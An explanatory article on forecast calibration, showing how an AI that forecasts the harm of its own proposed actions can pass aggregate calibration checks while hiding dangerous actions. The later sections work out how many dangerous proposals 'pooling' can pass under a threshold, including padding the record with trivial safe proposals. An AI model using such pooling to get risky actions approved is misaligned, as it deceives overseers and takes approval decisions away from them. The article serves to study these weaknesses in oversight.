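# Calibrated but misleading forecasts that pass aggregate calibration checks

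## Forecasts of harm, approval decisions and the calibration check

A probability forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it gives each of many days a 10% chance of rain, it should rain on about one in ten of them. Calibration is an old and respected test, but a forecaster can be calibrated over its whole record and still put the risk too low in a few cases, possibly the ones where somebody relied on the forecast to make a decision. This matters most when the forecaster has a stake in what people decide. This could happen in an arrangement now coming into use, in which an AI system proposes actions and forecasts their consequences, while people judge only whether those consequences are acceptable.

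### Who forecasts and who judges

Suppose an AI proposes a change to a hospital's booking software and attaches a probability that the change will cause serious harm. An overseer, either a person or a body, reads such forecasts, decides on the action and later checks the record. The overseer refuses any change with a stated probability above an approval threshold, say 5%.

The division of work is older than AI agents. In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposed a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets estimate which policies would raise it. A policy becomes law when speculators clearly expect it to raise welfare. Hanson did not want to give the forecasting to official expert advisers because they might serve their own interests, whereas speculators at least lose money when they are wrong.

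Basing approval of an AI's plans on forecasts is attractive because people often cannot follow a plan but can still judge where it leads. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that operates a vault full of machinery to protect a diamond. Many of its possible action sequences are far too complicated for a person to understand, but the person can look at a prediction of what the camera will show afterwards and tell at once whether it looks good. People therefore still decide what they want, which they are competent to do, and the overseer can apply one threshold to thousands of proposals in fields that nobody on its staff has mastered.

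Some existing designs partly do this. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system whose developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file needs the user's approval, while scrolling a page does not. For actions labelled "maybe", such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask the user. This scheme doesn't use probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that a separate AI estimate the probability that an action leads to harm, so that the system can block the action if the estimate crosses a threshold. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the same idea formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their guardrail withholds an answer when the predicted odds of harm if the system releases it exceed the odds if the system abstains by more than a set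 factor.

An overseer with excellent judgement will still approve the wrong things if the forecast of harm is wrong. In the vault example, some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted picture would look fine. That prediction may even be accurate, but the overseer lacks a fact that the predictor had to take into account to get the picture right.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the arrangement on four language models. By default, each model both proposed actions and predicted their consequences, and an automatic gate sent an action back for revision when the predicted consequences were bad enough. On digital workflows, the gate raised all four models' safety scores. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one model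 and fell for the other three. In one recorded run, the agent went ahead after a forecast of zero risk without any further check. Blocking more actions also did not make up for poor forecasts. When the researchers inverted one model's predictions, its safety score reached 90 out of 100, but its task completion score fell from 82 to 14.

An overseer can't tell whether the forecasts are any good just by counting right and wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues scored seven models' predictions on recorded runs and found that good overall accuracy could go with poor detection of the risky steps. If 5 steps in 100 are risky, a predictor that never warns is right 95% of the time. A probability forecast is also harder to score, because a forecast of 2% is neither right nor wrong when the harm happens. The estimate may have been fair and the harm bad luck.

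### Calibration and the ways to measure it

Nobody ever observes the real probability of harm from a single action, only whether harm followed. What the overseer can do is collect many forecasts and compare them with the outcomes. The formulation that most people quote dates from 1982, when Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, called a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, events with a stated probability of 30% go on to happen 30% of the time in the long run. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, put it in symbols. Let *p* be the stated probability and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *v* that it ever states,

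E[*y* | *p* = *v*] = *v*,

which means that among all the cases where it stated *v*, the average outcome is *v*. Dawid valued the criterion partly because it needs no repeated trials under constant conditions and no agreement about the "true" chance of rain on a given Tuesday.

Calibration is also useful to someone who has to act on a forecast. Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where carrying it on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without it incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the real chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 10%, and someone who has only a calibrated forecast should apply the same rule to the forecast. An approval threshold works the same way. The overseer picks 5% by weighing harms against benefits, and needs some assurance that it can treat a stated 4% as a real 4%.

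Hence the aggregate calibration check, a test of calibration over all resolved forecasts together, without separating kinds of case. It comes in several forms.

A reliability diagram, which Dawid calls the empirical calibration curve, plots how often an event happened against its stated probability. If harm follows 9 of the 100 actions rated at 10%, the diagram has a point at 10% across and 9% up, just below the diagonal where a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points would lie.

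Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, with each point weighted by its share of the forecasts. Suppose half of the forecasts are 10% and those events happen 14% of the time, while the other half are 40% and those events happen 38% of the time. The gaps are 4 and 2 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 3 percentage points. Real forecasts take many values, so analysts must sort them into bins before computing frequencies. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, warns that the result then depends on the arbitrary number and width of the bins.

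A forecaster can do well on either measure without knowing much. Dawid noted that someone who forecasts the long-term frequency of rain every day is calibrated, such as a forecaster who always says "30%" in a town where it rains on 30% of days. Such a forecaster lacks resolution, the extent to which stated probabilities separate cases whose actual frequencies differ.

The Brier score, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), depends on both calibration and resolution. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it rains and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it stays dry.

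The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% would expect a Brier score of 0.21 from stating 70% and a worse score, 0.25, from stating 90%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, the rule would not be proper, because the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 from stating 70% but only 0.30 from stating 100%. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general characterisation of proper rules in 1956, and in the 1970s researchers developed them into a principled way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

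The incentive to be honest holds for a forecaster whose only goal is a good score. A forecaster that also gains when the overseer approves its proposal has a reason to accept a slightly worse score in exchange for approval.

Many consequences are amounts, such as hours of downtime or money lost, and a single probability is not enough to forecast them. A forecast distribution spreads probability over all the possible values, for example a 50% chance of less than an hour's downtime, 45% for one to four hours and 5% for anything longer. A prediction interval gives only one range and its probability, as in Dawid's example of a 75% probability that the day's maximum temperature in Denver will be between 63 and 67 degrees Fahrenheit. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and a forecaster's 75% intervals are calibrated if their coverage is about 75%. The equivalent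 check for whole distributions is the PIT histogram, a chart of where outcomes fall within their forecast distributions, which is flat if the forecasts are calibrated.

### A thousand proposed actions

In a simple example, an AI proposes 1,000 actions. The probability of serious harm is 2% for 900 of them and 22% for the other 100. Only the AI can tell the two groups apart. The overseer approves any action with a stated probability of harm below 5%.

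The AI states 4% for every action. The overseer therefore approves all 1,000, and about 40 cases of serious harm follow, 18 from the large group and 22 from the small one. The AI stated only one probability, and harm occurred at that rate, so its record looks perfectly calibrated. If the AI had instead stated 2% for the large group and 22% for the small one, the overseer would have refused the 100 dangerous actions, and only about 18 harms would have followed.

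| | The AI states 4% for all | The AI states 2% or 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Actions approved | 1,000 | 900 |
| Actions refused | 0 | 100 |
| Expected cases of serious harm | 40 | 18 |
| Rate of harm among approved actions | 4% | 2% |

Refusing all 100 dangerous actions would also have had a downside. On average, 78 of them would have done no serious harm, and some might have been valuable. An overseer with all the facts might have raised the 5% limit to allow them. The overseer could have made that decision if the AI had honestly reported a 22% risk. By forecasting 4% for every action, the AI took the decision away from the overseer, even though its formal role was only to forecast.

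### What makes a forecast misleading

A forecast is misleading, in the sense that matters here, if the forecaster knew more than it stated and the difference changed the decision.

Christiano and colleagues use "know" for information that a model must have worked out in order to predict as well as it does. If a model predicts a picture of a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, it must represent the tampering somewhere, even if none of its outputs mention it. Likewise, the AI in the example knows that an action is dangerous if its computation separates that action from the safe ones and would yield 22% if it reported the result. Training that rewarded a model whenever people approved its proposals might be enough to make its reports differ from what it knows, without malice or anything like a plan. Bengio and colleagues want training never to reward a predictor for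 the downstream effects of its forecasts, so that it has no incentive to favor any outcome.

An AI could also state 4% for every action without intending to mislead. If its model of the risks were faulty, it might underestimate the danger of the 100 dangerous actions, overestimate that of the other 900, and sincerely rate them all at 4%. An AI that cannot tell the two groups apart, and has learned only that 4% of such proposals end badly, gives the best forecast it can when it states 4%. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", which leaves room for a predictor that makes mistakes or lacks data. In their safety argument, they set aside harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes and deal with predictors that understate harm in a coordinated way across many queries.

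The definition also requires that the decision change. The AI in the example misstates the risk of the 900 safer actions as 4% instead of 2%, but the overseer would have approved them either way. The 100 dangerous actions are the decision-relevant cases, the ones where the honest and stated forecasts lead to different decisions. Which cases are decision-relevant depends on the threshold as well as the forecasts. With a threshold of 25%, the overseer would have approved every action on honest forecasts too, so the uniform 4% would have changed nothing. With a threshold of 3%, the uniform 4% would have led the overseer to refuse every action. The 900 safer actions would then have been the decision-relevant ones, because the overseer would have approved them on honest forecasts.

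Dawid mentions a forecaster who tries to "cheat" by quoting probabilities other than their true assessments, in the hope of looking better calibrated. In the approval example, the good record is a by-product of forecasts that lead the overseer to approve 100 actions they would otherwise have turned down.

The remedy depends on which of these an overseer is facing. Sincere errors call for correction against past outcomes, and ignorance calls for more investigation or a better forecaster. Neither helps much if the AI already has the information and leaves it out. The overseer can't tell the three cases apart from the thousand stated probabilities and their outcomes, which are the same in each.

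## Which errors cancel out in each aggregate check

An aggregate check compares averages, so forecasts that are too high can offset forecasts that are too low. How much can cancel out depends on which forecasts the check averages together. The crudest check averages over the whole record, while the strictest averages only over cases with identical forecasts.

### Averages over the whole record and within bins

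Suppose every proposed action goes ahead during a trial period. An AI states a 2% risk of serious harm for 500 actions and a 10% risk for another 500, but the real risk is 6% for all 1,000. The simplest check compares the mean forecast with the overall frequency of harm. The mean forecast is 6% and about 60 actions cause harm, so the AI passes. Half of its forecasts are 4 percentage points too low and half are 4 points too high, so the errors cancel. An overseer who approves actions with a stated risk below 5% would approve the 500 rated at 2%, but would have refused them all given honest forecasts of 6%.

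Expected calibration error detects this if the bins separate 2% from 10%, but errors within a bin still cancel in the same way. Suppose a bin from 0 to 10% contains equal numbers of 1% and 9% forecasts, and the real risk of every action in it is 5%. The mean forecast and the expected frequency of harm are both 5%, so the bin adds nothing to the calibration error. The two would still match if the forecasts were in the wrong order, with harm following 9% of the actions rated at 1% and 1% of the actions rated at 9%. An overseer with a 5% threshold would then approve the riskier actions and refuse the safer ones.

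Narrower bins leave less room for errors to cancel, but they hold fewer cases. Among 100 actions with a real risk of 5%, the number of harms is typically between 1 and 9, so the gap between a stated 1% and a real 5% can vanish or double by chance. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, avoid choosing bins by hand. They fit a curve of observed frequencies that never falls as the stated probability rises, merging neighbouring stated values wherever the raw frequencies fall. In the example with the reversed forecasts, this method would merge the two stated values and assign 5% to both. But it would still plot that 5% separately against the stated 1% and the stated 9%, so both points would lie off the diagonal.

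Sometimes the bins come from the decisions themselves. In Wisconsin, an early warning system estimates each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, which the authorities use to sort pupils into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, use this case to separate several meanings of "calibrated". Graduation rates matched neither the individual predictions nor the average prediction within each risk category. The categories were still informative, because high-risk pupils graduated less often than the others. An overseer who approves or refuses actions also sorts them into bins, in this case two. The average forecast among approved actions can be exactly right even though some of them carry a risk far above the threshold.

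Expected calibration error also averages across bins, so a large gap on a few cases barely changes it. Suppose an AI is honest about 990 actions but states 3% for ten others with a real risk of 30%. Even if those ten are the only forecasts in their bin, they make up 1% of all forecasts, so their gap of 27 percentage points adds only 0.27 points to the error.

### Calibration at every stated value

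The full definition of calibration requires each stated probability, taken separately rather than in bins, to match how often the outcome occurs. The AI that stated 2% for one group of actions and 10% for the other fails this test, because harm follows 6% of the actions in each group.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, measure the failure with a calibration score, *K*. For each forecast they take the squared distance between the stated probability and the frequency of the event among all cases with that same stated probability, and then they average over the record. The Brier score *B* splits exactly into this score and a second one:

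*B* = *K* + *R*.

The refinement score *R* is the average variance of the outcomes among cases with the same forecast. It is low if the forecaster has sorted the cases so that nearly all those with the same forecast turn out alike. For the AI that stated 2% and 10%, *K* is 0.04² = 0.0016 and *R* is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. The error that would lead to 500 wrong approvals therefore makes up less than 3% of the Brier score.

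Foster and Hart illustrate the difference between calibration and refinement with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. A second says 50% every day. Both have a calibration score of 0 in the long run, but the first has a refinement score of 0 and the second has 0.25. A third forecaster says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days. These forecasts separate the days perfectly but give the wrong probabilities, so the refinement score is 0 and the calibration score is 1/16.

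Wrong numbers are the easier fault to repair. Once the record shows that harm follows 6% of the actions rated at 2%, the overseer can read every later 2% as 6%. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast as it comes in with the event's frequency after earlier identical forecasts lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by the whole calibration score, even if the pattern of events keeps changing. But no such correction can separate cases that received the same forecast, and checking calibration at every stated value still averages over them.

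### The PIT histogram

Errors can also cancel in a probability integral transform (PIT) histogram, the usual check for whole forecast distributions. An outcome's PIT value is the total probability, from 0 to 1, that the forecast gave to that outcome or anything lower. The downtime forecast in the previous section put 50% on less than an hour and 95% on four hours or less, so an outage of exactly one hour has a PIT value of 0.50, and an outage of four hours has a value of 0.95. The analyst calculates this value for every forecast in the record and draws a histogram of the results, usually with 10 or 20 bars.

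If the forecasts are right, an outcome lands in the lowest tenth of its own forecast distribution 10% of the time, in the next tenth another 10%, and so on, so the histogram's bars are level. This holds whatever the individual distributions look like, so forecasts of very different quantities can share one histogram. A U shape often means that the distributions are too narrow, a hump that they are too wide, and a slope that they are biased in one direction. The histogram also shows the coverage of the prediction intervals. With 20 bars, the middle 18 hold the outcomes that fell inside the central 90% intervals.

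However, each bar mixes outcomes from many forecasts, and a slope in one part of the record can cancel an opposite slope elsewhere. Meteorologists use a close relative of the PIT histogram called the rank histogram. They run a weather model many times, rank the observed value among the results and chart the ranks. Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that slopes can cancel in this chart too, so unreliable sets of forecasts can make it flat.

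Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, turned Hamill's example into a simulation. Each simulated day has a number μ, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, which represents everything that anyone could know about the weather. The outcome then comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and a perfect forecaster would state exactly that distribution. Hamill's forecaster is a master who knows μ but hands each day's forecast to one of three students at random:

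- The first student states a mean of μ + ½ and a variance of 1, so the forecast is too high.
- The second states a mean of μ − ½ and a variance of 1, so the forecast is too low.
- The third states the right mean, μ, but a variance of 1.69, so the forecast is too wide.

No forecast is ever right. The share of outcomes with a PIT value of at most *p* is

⅓ [Φ(*z* + ½) + Φ(*z* − ½) + Φ(1.3 *z*)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal and *z* is the point below which a share *p* of it lies. The 1.3 is the third student's standard deviation, the square root of 1.69. The formula gives these shares:

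| Forecasts | Outcomes in the lowest tenth of the forecast | In the middle eight tenths | In the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 21.7% | 74.5% | 3.7% |
| Too low | 3.7% | 74.5% | 21.7% |
| Too wide | 4.8% | 90.4% | 4.8% |
| All together | 10.1% | 79.8% | 10.1% |

The two biased students' forecasts together put too many outcomes at both ends, and the third student's put too many in the middle. These errors nearly cancel, so the total is almost what a perfect forecaster would get. Gneiting and colleagues calculate that the combined share never differs from *p* by more than 0.0032. In their simulation of 10,000 days, the 50% intervals contained 50.9% of outcomes and the 90% intervals 89.5%, compared with 51.2% and 90.0% for the perfect forecaster. A larger record would not help much, because a deviation of 0.0032 reaches the 5% critical value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a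 standard test of whether values are evenly spread, only at about 180,000 forecasts.

If the outcome is a financial loss, anyone who acts on the second student's forecasts would expect too small a loss. Whenever that student's distribution puts the chance of exceeding some limit at 5%, the real chance is 12.6%.

Other checks expose Hamill's forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues compared the average of all the forecast distributions with the distribution of the outcomes and found that the forecasts were too spread out overall. The forecaster also scored worse than the perfect one on proper scoring rules, averaging 0.61 against 0.56 on the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible cut-off value. An overseer who knew which student had made each forecast could also expose the problem by drawing a separate histogram for each of the three students.

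### How the notions of calibration are ordered

Statisticians have names for what these checks test, and the names make it possible to say which check is stronger.

| Notion | What it requires of forecast distributions | For yes/no outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal calibration | For every value, the average stated probability of staying at or below it equals the frequency with which outcomes do so | The mean forecast equals the mean outcome |
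| Probabilistic calibration | PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Calibration at every stated value |
| Auto-calibration | Among all cases with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution | Calibration at every stated value |

Auto-calibration implies the other two kinds of calibration. If the outcomes follow the forecast within every set of identical forecasts, then within each set the averages match and the PIT values are evenly spread, so both are also true over the whole record.

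Marginal and probabilistic calibration do not imply each other. One forecaster simulated by Gneiting and colleagues blends the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random. Its PIT histogram is exactly flat, but its forecasts are too spread out on average. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) gives the opposite case. The outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the forecaster picks one of several equal slices of that range at random and predicts that the outcome will fall inside it. With ten slices, the forecasts cover the range evenly on average, as the outcomes do, but nine out of ten forecasts miss because they are far too narrow.

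Even both together fall short of auto-calibration. Gneiting and Resin proved this with an example that has three possible outcomes, here read as no harm, minor harm and serious harm. The forecaster issues each of three forecasts a third of the time:

| Forecast | Stated chance of no, minor and serious harm | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
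| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

On average, the forecaster gives each outcome a probability of one third, and each happens a third of the time. The PIT histogram is also flat. The stated chances of serious harm even pass the yes/no test, because the forecaster states 25% for both A and B, where serious harm happens 40% and 10% of the time, respectively. An overseer who refuses anything above a 30% chance of serious harm would approve A by mistake. To find the error, the overseer would have to compare cases with the same whole forecast, which would separate A from B by their stated chances of minor harm. In practice, whole distributions rarely repeat exactly. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) notes that auto-calibration is typically hard to assess directly, so analysts commonly test conditions that it implies.

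For yes/no outcomes, a flat PIT histogram is equivalent to auto-calibration, as Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. Suppose the AI states a probability *v* of harm. The analyst draws the PIT value uniformly at random between 0 and 1 − *v* if no harm follows, and between 1 − *v* and 1 if harm does. If harm follows a share *q* of these forecasts, the PIT values have density (1 − *q*)/(1 − *v*) below 1 − *v* and *q*/*v* above it. These densities are equal only if *q* = *v*. Otherwise there is a step at 1 − *v*, and forecasts with other stated probabilities cannot cancel it because their steps are elsewhere.

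That argument holds only if the histogram is infinitely fine. With broad bars, errors can again cancel within a bar. For the AI that stated 2% and 10% when the real risk was 6%, the density is 0.78 between 0.90 and 0.98 and 1.80 above 0.98. A ten-bar histogram combines both ranges in its last bar, which would hold about 98 of the 1,000 values instead of 100, a difference too small to notice.

Auto-calibration is the strongest of these notions, but it still sorts cases only by the forecast itself. Gneiting and Resin call a forecast ideal relative to a body of information if it uses that information fully and correctly. An auto-calibrated forecast is ideal relative to the information in the forecast, which may be much less than the forecaster has. In the simulated weather, someone who ignores μ and forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day is auto-calibrated, as is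 the perfect forecaster, so both would pass every check in this ordering. But on a day when μ is 2, the perfect forecaster gives a 15.9% chance of an outcome above 3, while the other gives 1.7%, as on every other day.

### Passing without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without even knowing the long-run distribution of the weather, which a forecaster who ignores μ still needs. In their game, an opponent called Nature picks the sequence of events and the forecaster picks a forecasting method. If the method is a fixed rule, Nature can always prevent calibration, for example by making it rain exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%. But a forecaster who may choose each forecast partly at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as they like to the observed frequencies, given enough time, whatever the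 sequence of events.

In *Calibration*, a survey of the results that followed, Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof of a slightly weaker version. They fix the number of days and let the forecaster state only multiples of 1/*k*, such as whole percentages. The forecaster's loss is the calibration score. Suppose first that Nature has to announce its strategy, which may involve chance. The forecaster can then work out each day's probability of rain from that strategy and the events so far, and state it to the nearest multiple of 1/*k*. Over a long enough record, the calibration score will be small. The minimax theorem covers games like this one, where one side's loss is the other's gain. It implies that a forecaster who may randomise has a method that keeps the expected score just as low without hearing Nature's strategy, whatever that strategy is.

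The method uses only past events and past forecasts, so it needs no theory or measurements of the weather. However, it takes time to pass the calibration check. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) reports that known randomised methods reduce calibration error in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts.

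A tougher calibration test does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, and the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. The forecasts look calibrated on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. An overseer could add a rule to the test that checks those days separately, and then add more rules. But Foster and Vohra's survey reports that for any list of such rules, even an infinite one that includes every rule a computer could apply, some randomised forecasting method passes them all in the long run. A theorem by Sandroni extends beyond calibration to any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and, with high probability, passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass any such test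 with the same high probability. Keeping the choice of test secret does not help, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of tests.

These theorems prove that a suitable method exists, but it may be very hard to carry out. The survey presents a quick test, due to Fortnow and Vohra, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which the survey describes as unlikely. Foster and Hart conclude, more practically, that expertise should be tested by the Brier score. No method can bring that score to zero in every case. If rain is as unpredictable as a fair coin, the score stays at 0.25 or above. When the weather does have a pattern, only a forecaster who has found it can sort the days well enough to lower the score.

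A pass is therefore weak evidence that an AI knows which actions are dangerous, because an AI without that knowledge could also pass. A clear failure is more informative, since it means the stated numbers cannot be relied on as stated. The 1998 result also depends on the forecaster learning each outcome before making the next forecast. An AI that submits 1,000 forecasts in one batch cannot correct itself between forecasts, so it would need some advance knowledge to pass. Knowing the average rate of harm would be enough, and it could learn that from the previous batch.

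## Hiding dangerous actions among safe ones at the same stated probability

An AI can pass a calibration check by stating the average rate of harm every time, even if it has no other information about risk. An AI with much more information can also pass by pooling, which means stating one probability for cases it can distinguish by risk. The AI in the opening example pooled when it stated 4% for each of 1,000 actions, of which 900 had a 2% risk and 100 had a 22% risk. Pooling passes even calibration at every stated value, the strictest of the checks for yes/no outcomes, because that check still averages over all cases with the same stated probability.

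### How many dangerous actions the safe ones can cover

In the example, the AI understates the risk of each of the 100 dangerous actions by 18 percentage points and overstates the risk of each of the 900 safe ones by 2. Both sets of errors total 1,800 points, so they cancel out. The AI loses no approvals by overstating the risk of the safe actions, since the overseer accepts a 4% risk as readily as a 2% risk.

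At a stated 4%, each dangerous action needs nine safe ones as cover (18 divided by 2), which is why 900 safe actions hide exactly 100. The AI can hide more if it moves closer to the approval threshold of 5%. There it understates each dangerous action by 17 points and overstates each safe one by 3, so a dangerous action needs only (22 − 5)/(5 − 2), or about 5.7, safe ones. The 900 safe actions can then hide 158 dangerous ones, all at a stated 4.99%. In general, if dangerous actions have risk *d*, safe ones have risk *s* and the threshold is *t*, the number of safe actions needed for each dangerous one is

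(*d* − *t*)/(*t* − *s*).

A lower threshold reduces the number that the AI can hide:

| Approval threshold | Safe actions needed per dangerous one | Dangerous actions that 900 safe ones can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.3 | 385 |
| 5% | 5.7 | 158 |
| 3% | 19 | 47 |

The number of dangerous actions that can be hidden reaches zero only when the threshold is so low that the overseer also refuses the 2% actions. Hiding a more dangerous action takes more safe ones, but even an action that is certain to cause serious harm needs only about 32 at a 5% threshold, so the 900 safe actions could hide 28 such actions.

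The AI also doesn't need all its safe actions to hide the dangerous ones. To hide the original 100 dangerous actions just below 5%, it needs 567 safe ones, and it can honestly state 2% for the other 333. Its record then contains two stated probabilities, both accurate on average, so it appears to distinguish riskier actions from safer ones.

An AI that chooses what to propose can also create the safe actions that hide the dangerous ones. If it adds trivial proposals with no risk, such as rewording a help page, each action with a 22% risk needs only 3.4 of them to bring the average down to the stated probability. An overseer might trust the AI more after a long run of harmless proposals, even though those proposals help the dangerous ones pass the calibration check.

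Calibration limits what pooling can achieve. The stated probabilities must still average out to the real rate of harm, so the AI cannot make its proposals as a whole look safer than they are. It also cannot state 1% for any group if every action carries a risk of at least 2%. If every action carried a risk above 5%, pooling could not get any of them approved.

### What pooling does to the Brier score

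Although pooling leaves calibration intact, it makes the Brier score worse. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, writes as

*B* = REL − RES + UNC.

- Reliability (REL) is, despite its name, a measure of error, the same quantity as Foster and Hart's calibration score.
- Resolution (RES) is the average squared distance between the frequency of the event at each stated probability and its overall frequency.
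- Uncertainty (UNC) is *ō*(1 − *ō*), where *ō* is the overall frequency. It depends on the events alone, so the forecaster has no influence on it.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives the last two terms from the law of total variance. The variance of the outcomes equals the variance within groups that share a forecast plus the variance between the groups' frequencies. The variance between groups is the resolution. When the AI merges two groups, the variance between them becomes variance within the merged group.

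In the running example, harm follows 4% of the actions, so the uncertainty is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. If the AI is honest, its resolution is

0.9 × (0.02 − 0.04)² + 0.1 × (0.22 − 0.04)² = 0.0036.

Its reliability term is zero, so its expected Brier score is 0.0384 − 0.0036 = 0.0348. If the AI states 4% for everything, there is only one group, its frequency is the overall frequency, and the resolution is zero. The expected score rises to 0.0384, and the whole difference of 0.0036 is lost resolution. Three other ways of forecasting the same thousand actions help to show what the terms pick up:

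| Stated probabilities | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 2% or 22% | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0384 | 0.0348 |
| Pooled: 4% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.0384 |
| Ten dangerous actions pooled with the safe ones at 2.2%, the other 90 at 22% | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.0384 | 0.0352 |
| Everything 8 points too high: 10% or 30% | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | 0.0384 | 0.0412 |
| Reversed: 22% for safe actions, 2% for dangerous ones | 0.0400 | 0.0036 | 0.0384 | 0.0748 |

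The AI whose numbers are all 8 points too high gets a worse Brier score than the AI that pools, but it is more useful. The overseer can learn from the record to subtract 8 points, whereas no statistical correction can restore lost resolution, as Zhu and Ebert note in their guidance for weather forecasters. An overseer who chose by Brier score alone would therefore pick the AI whose fault can't be corrected. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, warns that no general rule determines how a proper score ranks such forecasters, since one forecaster's poor reliability can outweigh another's poor resolution.

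The reversed forecasts have the same resolution as the honest ones. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction, so a forecaster who always states the opposite of what happens has the highest possible resolution. This error shows up in the reliability term, so resolution is of little use to the overseer unless they check reliability too.

Resolution is also hard to judge on its own, because the overseer doesn't know how much was achievable. Its upper limit equals the uncertainty, 0.0384 here, but only a forecaster who foresees every harm with certainty could reach that. The honest AI's resolution is 0.0036, less than a tenth of the limit. An overseer who sees a resolution of zero can't conclude that 0.0036 was possible, because the harms might have been too hard to predict.

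The differences in score are also small. Over a thousand actions, chance variation in which ones cause harm typically moves the Brier score by about 0.005 in either direction, which is more than pooling raises it. An AI that hides only the ten dangerous actions it most wants approved raises its expected score by 0.0004.

Forecasts can also gain resolution from information their users already have. Siegert analysed forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe from 1983 to 2009, using the continuous ranked probability score. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees relative to a reference forecast that gave the same spread of past temperatures every year, but only 0.043 degrees relative to one based on the previous summer's temperature, which captured much of the warming trend. An AI could likewise gain resolution by stating a higher risk for deleting a database than for renaming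 a file, a difference the overseer already knew about, while giving all actions of the same kind the same probability.

### Why the record cannot separate pooling from ignorance

Suppose each proposed action independently has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous action has a 22% chance of causing harm, and a safe one has a 2% chance. The pooling AI can tell which kind each action is but states a 4% chance of harm for all of them. An honest forecaster who cannot tell also states 4%, because 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%. In both cases, the record contains only forecasts and outcomes. Every forecast is 4%, and each action independently has a 4% chance of causing harm.

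The two lists have the same probability distribution, so any test that uses only the pairs will fail the pooling AI and the honest, ignorant forecaster equally often, however long the record is. A test that hardly ever fails honest forecasters for knowing too little will therefore hardly ever fail an AI that pools. This problem is more serious than the one posed by Hamill's forecaster, whose errors would show up in a PIT histogram if the record were long enough.

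The argument also works when the AI states many different probabilities. If the AI is calibrated, a share *p* of the actions for which it states *p* lead to harm. A forecaster who knew only the number the pooling AI would state for each action would therefore honestly estimate that same number. So an honest forecaster with less information could have produced any record that a calibrated, pooling AI can produce.

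Bröcker describes the same relationship from the side of the better-informed forecaster. One forecasting scheme is "sufficient" for another if its user could imitate the other by drawing suitable random forecasts based on their own. The imitation would earn the same expected score as the original, because that score depends only on how often each forecast occurs with each outcome. A better-informed forecaster can therefore always match the expected score of a less-informed one.

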